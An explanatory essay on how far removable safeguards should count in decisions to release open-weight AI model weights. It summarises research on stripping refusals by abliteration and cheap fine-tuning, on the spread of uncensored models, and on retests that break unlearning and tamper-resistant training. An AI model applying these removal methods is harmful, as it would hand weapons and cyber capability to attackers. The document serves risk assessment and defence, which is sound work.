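# Should removable safeguards count when deciding whether to release AI model weights?

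## What would it mean to count a removable safeguard?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, and OpenAI released one, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Developers usually build safeguards into these models or ship safeguards with them, such as training the model to refuse to help with a weapon, but anyone who has the weights can remove many of them. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore has to decide whether a safeguard that works only while recipients leave it in place should lower its estimate of the danger.

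### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that these numbers encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can therefore run the model. They do not have the training data, and often not the training code either, so "open-weight" describes most releases of weights better than "open-source".

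A closed model stays on the developer's own servers. Users reach it through a website or an API (a way for other software to send it requests), so the developer can screen what goes in and out, watch for abuse, ban accounts and change the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

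A developer cannot ban people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, or read their logs. It can publish a repaired version, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) it cannot ensure that every existing copy is updated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts taking down the download page as a way to slow a model's spread, but copies also travel by other routes. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The largest models are a partial exception because they mostly run in commercial data centres, where there is at least an operator to send a legal demand to.

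All of this makes publication a one-way decision. A developer can open a closed model next year, but it cannot close an open one.

### Thresholds, and the risk that remains

A release threshold is the level of risk or capability above which a developer says it will not publish the weights. Thresholds are usually part of a company's safety policy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes such policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model's measured capability crosses a given line, the company takes a step it has already specified, which may be to withhold the model.

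DeepSeek summarised a policy of this sort on December 3, 2026. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company places each candidate in one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. L1 models fall below the strongest open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek may publish them. L2 models match or beat that model but fall short of the frontier, and they need extra analysis, strict mitigations and the approval of an ethics committee. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of L3 models, which are at or beyond the frontier, unless its analysis finds a documented safety margin between the residual risk and a red line. Other companies set different thresholds, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider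 too dangerous to open.

"Residual risk" carries most of the weight in a rule like DeepSeek's. Inherent risk is the risk a release would carry with no mitigations in place, a mitigation (or safeguard) being any measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is what remains once the assessor has taken the mitigations into account:

residual risk = inherent risk − credit

Credit here is the amount by which the assessor lets the mitigations lower the risk estimate. The dispute is about how large that amount may be.

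The vocabulary of residual risk comes from older safety-critical industries. In those industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe enough, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner of a chemical plant can also inspect the relief valve every month. A developer that publishes weights accepts the residual risk once, on everyone's behalf, and then gives control of the safeguards to whoever downloads the model. Language written for controlled systems can obscure this difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which one developer promises to assess residual risk in light of "the mitigations that have been implemented". A filter on the company's own server stays implemented, but after release, refusals in a published model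 last only as long as each downloader chooses to keep them.

### One model, two verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a developer decides not to publish any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hazardous biology tasks. Its new model completes 6 percent because it refuses nearly all of them. Testers then train the model to stop refusing, and it completes 41 percent of the same tasks, using knowledge it already had. Without its safeguards, the model scores about twice the developer's limit, so it passes only if the developer counts them.

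Both numbers are correct. The lower one describes the model as downloaded, and the higher one describes it after the user, or someone else who shared a copy, has removed the refusals. Suppose the developer wants to combine them into an average, using the score as a crude proxy for risk. If a share *s* of would-be attackers get a copy without refusals, the average is 6 + 35*s*, which stays under 20 only while *s* is below 0.4. The developer would therefore have to argue that more than 60% of would-be attackers never obtain such a copy.

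That claim is harder to support than it may look, because attackers don't each have to remove the safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developed jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, divides potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. It points out that these groups interact, since a professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. A single competent upload can therefore raise *s* substantially.

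### Where the safeguards sit

Casper and colleagues sort mitigations by stage of a model's life, from training data to monitoring after release. The UK AI Security Institute sorts them into measures built into the model, add-ons around it, and procedures such as audits. For deciding whether a safeguard should count, it is more useful to sort by where the safeguard sits, because that largely determines what someone holding the weights must do to remove it.

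Some safeguards sit outside the weights. A developer may release a bundled safeguard model, which screens prompts or answers, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Users can disable the filter simply by not running it. For that reason, Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that recipients can trivially disable such add-ons, but says they still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give honest companies something to build into their products. A licence cannot technically prevent the uses it forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

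Refusal training changes a model's weights to alter its behaviour. The model learns to decline harmful requests but still has whatever knowledge it would need to comply. Undoing this training takes some work, usually fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on new data. Measurements suggest that little of this work is needed.

Another group of methods targets the knowledge itself after training. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove or suppress particular facts or skills, so that even a model willing to answer couldn't give a useful answer. Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hold when someone else fine-tunes the weights. If these methods worked as intended, the stripped model in the invented case would score close to the intact one, and there would be little left to argue about. But it is difficult to tell whether knowledge has been removed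 or is just hard to reach.

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so there is no separate layer for a user to remove. As Tse and colleagues put it, a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user can still try to teach the model that capability, or supply the missing documents along with the question, and filtering does not stop the model from using them.

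"Removable" is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removal hard enough. A claim that a safeguard is durable therefore means little unless the tester specifies how much compute, data, skill and time they assume an attacker has. For example, a safeguard that withstands an afternoon of fine-tuning on one rented processor may still fail against a funded team with a month to work.

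### Four things a tester might be testing

Reports of safety tests often say that a company tested "the model", but this could mean any of four things, and a test of each is evidence about a different question.

| Test object | What it is | What a result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | The weights the public will get, safeguards intact | What ordinary users will meet, including how the model holds up against trick prompts | What the model can do after modification |
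| Unmitigated weights | A version that never received the safeguards in question | The capability underneath, with no doubt about whether removal worked | How hard it is to get there from the published version |
| Stripped weights | The release candidate after testers have tried to remove its safeguards | What an attacker with a similar budget would have | What a better attacker would have |
| Weights fine-tuned for dangerous capability | The release candidate after extra training in the hazardous subject | How far the model can go as a starting point for a determined actor | How much of the danger was there before the extra training |

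Unmitigated and stripped weights are easy to confuse because both comply with harmful requests. A developer often already has unmitigated weights, such as a copy saved before refusal training. If that copy scores high and the release candidate scores low after its safeguard is stripped, the safeguard may have removed capability from the model, or the testers may have been bad at stripping it. You can't tell which from the two scores alone. The comparison costs more for data filtering, because an unfiltered version exists only if somebody trains a second model on the unfiltered data.

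The term "malicious fine-tuning" adds to the confusion because it covers any fine-tuning in which testers act as attackers. They may be removing the model's refusals or raising its skill in a dangerous subject, and a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the first kind of test. Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines trained variants to comply with harmful requests, then ran its chemical, biological and cyber tests on them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in both ways.

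DeepSeek's policy shows why these definitions matter. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company requires every model it plans to publish to be tested without service-layer guardrails, since those are not released with the weights. The rule is sensible, but it removes only server filters that the public would never have received. Any refusals trained into the weights remain, so the test, as described, evaluates the model as released.

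Tse and colleagues say that ordinary testing by prompt and response gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound. The first claim is right, but "upper bound" seems too strong. A tampering test finds what one team managed with one budget, and the next team may manage more, so the result is better treated as another lower bound, though a higher one.

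### Full credit, no credit, or something between

Giving safeguards full credit means judging the model as it is on release day, with everything the developer has built in or shipped alongside it. In the invented case, the score that counts is 6. A developer would ordinarily assess a hosted service this way, and it requires no evidence beyond tests of the model as released.

Giving no credit means judging the weights as if the removable safeguards were absent, so the score that counts is 41. Thinking Machines gives no credit for refusals, which it says "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". It still published Inkling, because the variants without refusals remained comparable to open-weight models already available. Its standard was marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. By that standard, even the model that scores 41 might pass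 if another that scores 40 is already in circulation. A developer chooses its baseline separately from how much credit it gives safeguards, so it can be strict about one and lenient about the other. NTIA favours the marginal approach but warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

The intermediate answer is to credit a safeguard in proportion to its proven durability. A filter that a user can switch off would count for almost nothing against a deliberate attacker, while data filtering that withstands serious attempts to restore the missing knowledge might count for a good deal. Tse and colleagues lean toward this answer when they write that residual risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training after release. They also want assessors to report the risk estimate with wider uncertainty than they would for a model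 behind an API. This approach needs the strongest evidence, because somebody has to attack the safeguard seriously, state the budget, and then convert how long the safeguard lasted into an amount of risk. Tse and colleagues don't say how to make that conversion.

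## How easily do refusal training and bundled filters come off?

To credit a safeguard in proportion to its durability, we have to know how durable it is. The evidence fairly consistently shows that users can remove bundled filters and refusal training quickly and cheaply, and that the model keeps nearly all of its knowledge.

### A filter protects whoever runs it

A bundled safeguard model only labels text as acceptable or not. Other software has to pass it the text and act on the label, and anyone who runs the main model on their own machine chooses that software. Leaving the filter out takes no extra work, so its accuracy makes no difference to an attacker.

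The filter matters more when people use the model through an honest company's service. If a hospital hosts a chatbot built on an open-weight model, its patients cannot turn the filter off, because they can reach the model only through the hospital. For this reason, Casper and colleagues say such tools can be "very valuable" to release with the weights.

Such companies may need a filter more than they realise, because adapting a model to a new job can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent this, reports that refusals weakened in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on medical questions and also after fine-tuning on general instructions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples in which every answer was safe, and the share of dangerous biology requests it complied with rose from roughly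 zero to 86%. A company could do this by accident and put the resulting model online. A separate filter would still work, because the fine-tuning doesn't change the filter.

A bundled filter should therefore count somewhat in estimates of accidents and of misuse by a deployer's customers. Meta offers filters alongside its Llama models, and DeepSeek has tested models with and without one. But a good score with the filter on is no evidence of what an attacker who has the weights could do.

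### Refusing is different from not knowing

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and does not reward the model for forgetting chemistry. Developers would not want the model to forget it, because students need the same chemistry.

Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Suppressing that part made models much more likely to answer. This kind of removal is usually called "abliteration", and it needs no further training.

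Safety training could be removed cheaply even before that discovery. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes another team that used about 100 examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card to get Llama 2 to comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. Both teams had expertise, but by May 2026 free software had automated the job and could finish it in as little as a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR.

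### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, set out to measure how much danger refusals were hiding. Ideally they would have put realistic dangerous questions to each model and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they combined two simpler measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

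safety gap = score without safeguards − score as released

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but stand in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, so refusals could not hide a model's knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model went along with, as judged by another language model. They wrote new requests for this test, 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Multiplying the two measures gives a low score both to a knowledgeable model that always refuses and to one that complies but lacks the knowledge.

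They tested two model families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The table gives the biology results before and after fine-tuning on just 51 examples, the only deliberate attack they managed to run on every size. Each score is the product of published figures, and the gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Score as released | Score without safeguards | Safety gap |
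|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
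| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Compliance jumped while accuracy hardly changed, except in the smallest Qwen model, so the models already had the knowledge. The pattern was the same in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the 405B model's compliance rose from 6% to 86% and from 5% to 87%, respectively. Abliteration raised compliance even more than fine-tuning did. Every model of 7 billion parameters or more on which it worked complied with at least 98% of the requests in all three subjects. The team could not produce a good abliterated version of the 405B model or the smallest Qwen model.

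The main finding, that the gap widens as models grow, holds between the smallest and largest models in each family but not at every step. Llama 3.3 70B scores higher than the 8B model once stripped, but its gap is smaller because the released version already complied with 18% of the requests. In the Qwen family, more than half of the widening between 1.5B and 72B comes from the bigger model refusing more often as released. The smallest Qwen models rarely refused as released, so there was little refusal to remove.

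The gap measures how much the assessed risk would fall if a developer gave refusals full credit, which is the amount in dispute. It is a poor measure of danger, since a model released with no safeguards would have a gap of zero. The score without safeguards is more useful for comparison with a release threshold, and it rises at every step in the Llama family. Apart from the 70B model, the released Llamas all score between 0.00 and 0.03. A developer who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

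Removing refusal training by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models lost less, and the 405B model lost only 5 points. Abliteration left quality about the same.

A score of 0.68 is not a probability, though, and picking the right option in a question about a pathogen requires far less than making a weapon. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that the product will overstate the danger if models are worse at real dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes. The study also covers only two model families with ordinary safety training, and no models with tamper-resistant safeguards. It provides strong evidence that refusals concealed knowledge without removing it, but only weak evidence about how much harm that knowledge could do. OpenAI later addressed this harder question by removing refusals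 from gpt-oss and measuring what the model could then do.

### How many stripped models are in circulation?

The often-quoted figure of about 7,000 models comes from Stephen Casper's late-2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. It is based on a search of Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" or "abliterated". Anyone could repeat the search, but it counts labels. Nobody had checked whether each model complied with harmful requests, and one model repackaged five times would be counted five times. Later counts by label are similar. WYSU gives over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 models with any of three such tags in July 2026.

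The most informative count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original stripped models separately from 8,164 compressed copies of them and a few hundred merged models and datasets. The 3,471 figure is approximate because a language model did the sorting without human checks, and the search missed private collections and other hosting sites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues used a different method to gather 17,104 candidates and, as 10a Labs reports, judged about 11,000 of them uncensored. All of these totals are in the thousands, and they differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

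The labels are mostly accurate as well. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models, which complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The prompts covered topics such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. The test scored only willingness, so the results don't show whether the answers would help a criminal. There is evidence of both willingness and ability for one recent model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its refusals removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

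### One upload can serve thousands of people

Once somebody has uploaded a stripped model, other people make it easier to use. In the 10a Labs data, the people who repackage models are mostly not the people who stripped them, and they compress the files to run on consumer hardware. Ollama, a program that can fetch and start a model with a single command, then distributes many of these models. Software developers build chatbots and other tools on top of them. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 110 mention Telegram, where a user only has to type a message.

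Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of stripped models. New applications on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before automated removal tools increased the supply of models, and it happened as Ollama's distribution system was maturing. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

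Some models are too large to run on a laptop, but customers can pay to use hosted versions with the refusals removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. Less than a year later, a startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, within about a month of the original's release, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup still blocks content such as child sexual abuse material, but it intends the model for work that includes offensive hacking.

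Takedowns help only a little. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 variant advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found other stripped models from the same creator still on the site. However, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could make casual access harder by acting against a few suppliers.

In the invented case, the developer needed more than 60% of would-be attackers never to obtain a copy without refusals. That assumption now looks very hard to defend for a popular model, because the main obstacle for an attacker is having to search for such a copy online. The 60% covers only people who already want to do harm, so the assumption is no safer if most people who download these variants are harmless. That may well be the case. WYSU mentions security research and police simulations among the legitimate uses, and evidence of criminal use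 is still largely anecdotal.

### People misuse hosted models too

Defenders of open release can fairly reply that hosted models are not safe either, since refusal training is apparently no more robust on a company's servers than in a download. Users have bypassed popular chatbots' refusals by phrasing requests as poems, and WYSU notes that people have used such chatbots to plan mass violence. Zhan and colleagues removed the refusals of a closed model, GPT-4, through its own fine-tuning service.

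However, a host can back up a model's refusals with its own filter, logs and account bans. It can check who its customers are, and screen or close a fine-tuning service that people abuse. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model. It can respond to a report by changing the service for everyone at once, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

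A host can also give different people different models. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would route certain cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Only vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Once weights are public, a developer can't reserve the unrestricted version for hospitals and security firms.

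None of these controls is perfect, but together they force an attacker to keep succeeding while the host is watching. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that capable open weights remove that difficulty and let attackers run long hacking jobs "from the shadows". The reply about hosted misuse therefore supports putting little trust in refusals anywhere, which is not the conclusion its proponents want. A host can do without that trust because it has other defences, but a publisher of weights that relies on refusals often has none.

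The reply is stronger on marginal risk, because a host's restrictions achieve less once a comparable model is free to download. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. As open models get closer to the restricted ones, each new release adds less danger, whether or not anyone counts its refusals as a safeguard.

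## Do unlearning and tamper-resistant training hold up?

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge behind them stays in the weights. A developer could reasonably count unlearning, which targets that knowledge directly, or tamper-resistant training as a safeguard if either worked. So far, outside testers have broken nearly every method they have tried, usually with brief fine-tuning, and the most resistant method left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

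### How unlearning works

Researchers first studied unlearning for privacy, to make a model forget particular people's data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied it to hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They spent more than $200,000 building the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice questions that Dombrowski and colleagues later used to measure the safety gap. The paper also presented an unlearning method, CUT.

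As a language model reads a text, each of its layers converts the text into a long list of numbers, or activations, which the next layer works from. CUT garbles the activations that hazardous text produces and tries to leave the rest alone. It needs a "forget set" of hazardous material, such as the biology papers behind the benchmark's questions, and a "retain set" of harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. It then fine-tunes the model to make this total as small as possible:

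forget loss = average over hazardous text *x* of ‖new(*x*) − (old(*x*) + *c*·*h*)‖²

retain loss = average over harmless text *x* of ‖new(*x*) − old(*x*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* · retain loss

Here old(*x*) and new(*x*) are the activations of the original and updated models at one chosen layer, and *h* is a direction that represents ignorance. The researchers computed *h* by telling the original model that it was a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism, then that it was an expert, and subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. The number *c* sets how far to push the activations along *h*, and *α* sets how much weight to give to keeping the activations on harmless text unchanged. A revised version of the method, RMU, uses a random direction instead.

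On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also removed much of the model's knowledge of related subjects that students and defenders need, such as introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

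Li and colleagues also had some early evidence that the knowledge was gone. A simple classifier trained to read answers off the unlearned model's activations barely beat chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got a correct answer out of the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model in under 50 rounds, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 rounds and seven hours on one processor. The search covered only one question per subject, and neither test changed the model's weights. The second limit matters less for closed models, the main use Li and colleagues proposed, because the provider can apply unlearning just before serving the model. With open weights, an attacker can change the weights after unlearning has been applied.

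### Suppressed or removed?

A score near 25% could mean that the facts are gone from the weights, or that they are still there and an attacker can try to recover them.

One way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it is to fine-tune the model on data that contains nothing about the forgotten subject. If the model's knowledge of virology comes back, it must have been there already, because the new data couldn't have taught it. Researchers can sometimes recover the knowledge without any training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that altered an unlearned model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The experimenters concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does.

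This is fairly unsurprising given CUT's formula, which rewards the model for having strange activations on hazardous text but not for deleting facts. Li and colleagues also found that they needed to update only three of the model's layers, so whatever the other layers had stored was left unchanged.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to real removal. It trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns the old one's behavior but not the knowledge left in its weights, so it has much less to recover and resists relearning considerably better. The drawback is that training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute. A variant uses less by starting from a partly scrambled copy of the old weights. In tests on language and arithmetic skills, more scrambling made the model more resistant, but repairing it generally took more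 compute.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training instead simulates the attack during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which is designed to protect either unlearning or refusals. The paper assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for, say, 500 steps, where each step updates the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. It also assumes the attacker will not spend a large share of what the model originally cost to train.

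In the biology version, the training goes as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model, so that there is a safeguard to protect.
2. Attack a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
4. Adjust the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will do worse, while holding the original's behaviour on harmless text steady. This is the outer loop.
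5. Repeat 750 times, drawing the attacks from several datasets.

The outer loop solves this problem:

minimise over *θ*:  *λ*₁ · E[ *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) ] + *λ*₂ · *L*_retain(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, *L*_TR, is low when the attacked copy is useless on the hazardous subject. *L*_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its activations stay close to their original values. The two *λ*s set how much each loss counts, and in biology tamper resistance counted four times as much as retention.

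Tamirisa and colleagues chose an *L*_TR that rewards uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would assign equal probability to every possible next word. This worked better than rewarding the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible. With that reward, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell, so the model had learned only to delay the attacker briefly. Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights would alter the model 64 steps later takes a great deal of computation, so TAR simplifies by treating the whole attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

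TAR's results looked very promising. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, the model protected by TAR averaged 35.2% accuracy on the biology questions, compared with 64.9% for a model protected by RMU and 70.5% for one with no protection. It averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity, close to the score expected from guessing. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The version of TAR that protects refusals did less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

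The paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and acknowledges that the protection varies with the type of fine-tuning.

### The same attack, run five times

The smaller claim is probably due partly to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), in which Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, had reported that a model trained with it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

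The original test code fed in the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds tested, the most successful attack run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no protection. They then repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that one restored accuracy to about 45%. For each attack, the most successful of five new runs restored accuracy to above 60%.

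The original numbers fell within the range of the repeated runs, but they were a poor guide to what an attacker would end up with, because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best resulting model. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that defeats 70% of runs therefore fails 83% of the time against an attacker who tries five times.

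Averaging over different attacks causes a similar problem. TAR's original headline figure was a mean over 28 attacks. Only two of these used LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and trains a small set of added parameters. A real attacker would use LoRA because it was the method that got through, but it counted for only one fourteenth of the mean.

Other small changes also mattered. A widely used training library made attacks more reliable than the original papers' custom code did. A slightly different training schedule made an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed work consistently. The first public version of the TAR model required no attack. Putting the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and reading the whole answer instead of only the first letter raised its biology accuracy from chance to above 45%.

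Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its general abilities had declined much more than the original tests suggested. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school-level maths problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a coding test. It was also more likely to help with other kinds of harm, complying with 18.8% of the requests on one test, compared with 4.3% for the unmodified model.

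Fine-tuning on harmless data showed that neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed what it was supposed to remove, which I think is the most damaging result for any method called unlearning. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, the text whose knowledge it was meant to preserve, brought back most of its accuracy on the biology questions. Just 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions.

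### What prompting misses

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer would miss by testing an unlearned model only with questions, however clever. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each, then added one public TAR model for a total of 65. They attacked every model in eleven ways, five of which searched for prompts and six of which tampered with the model's weights or activations.

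The table shows the best version from each method. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on the biology questions, and the last gives a score for the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
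| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting scored highest on the researchers' combined measure of forgetting and general ability. The best prompt attack against it recovered only two points, but tampering recovered 40, so a developer who tested only with prompts would wrongly conclude that the model had lost its biology knowledge. For every method except TAR, tampering recovered between 31 and 47 points, while prompting never recovered more than 14.

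Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR held up, but its conversation score of 1.2 means that it had trouble producing fluent text, and Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. Overwriting a model's weights with random numbers would also be very hard to undo, but the model would be useless. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), on predicting which unlearned models will resist relearning, makes the general point that a model that has lost its usefulness is not robust in any sense that matters.

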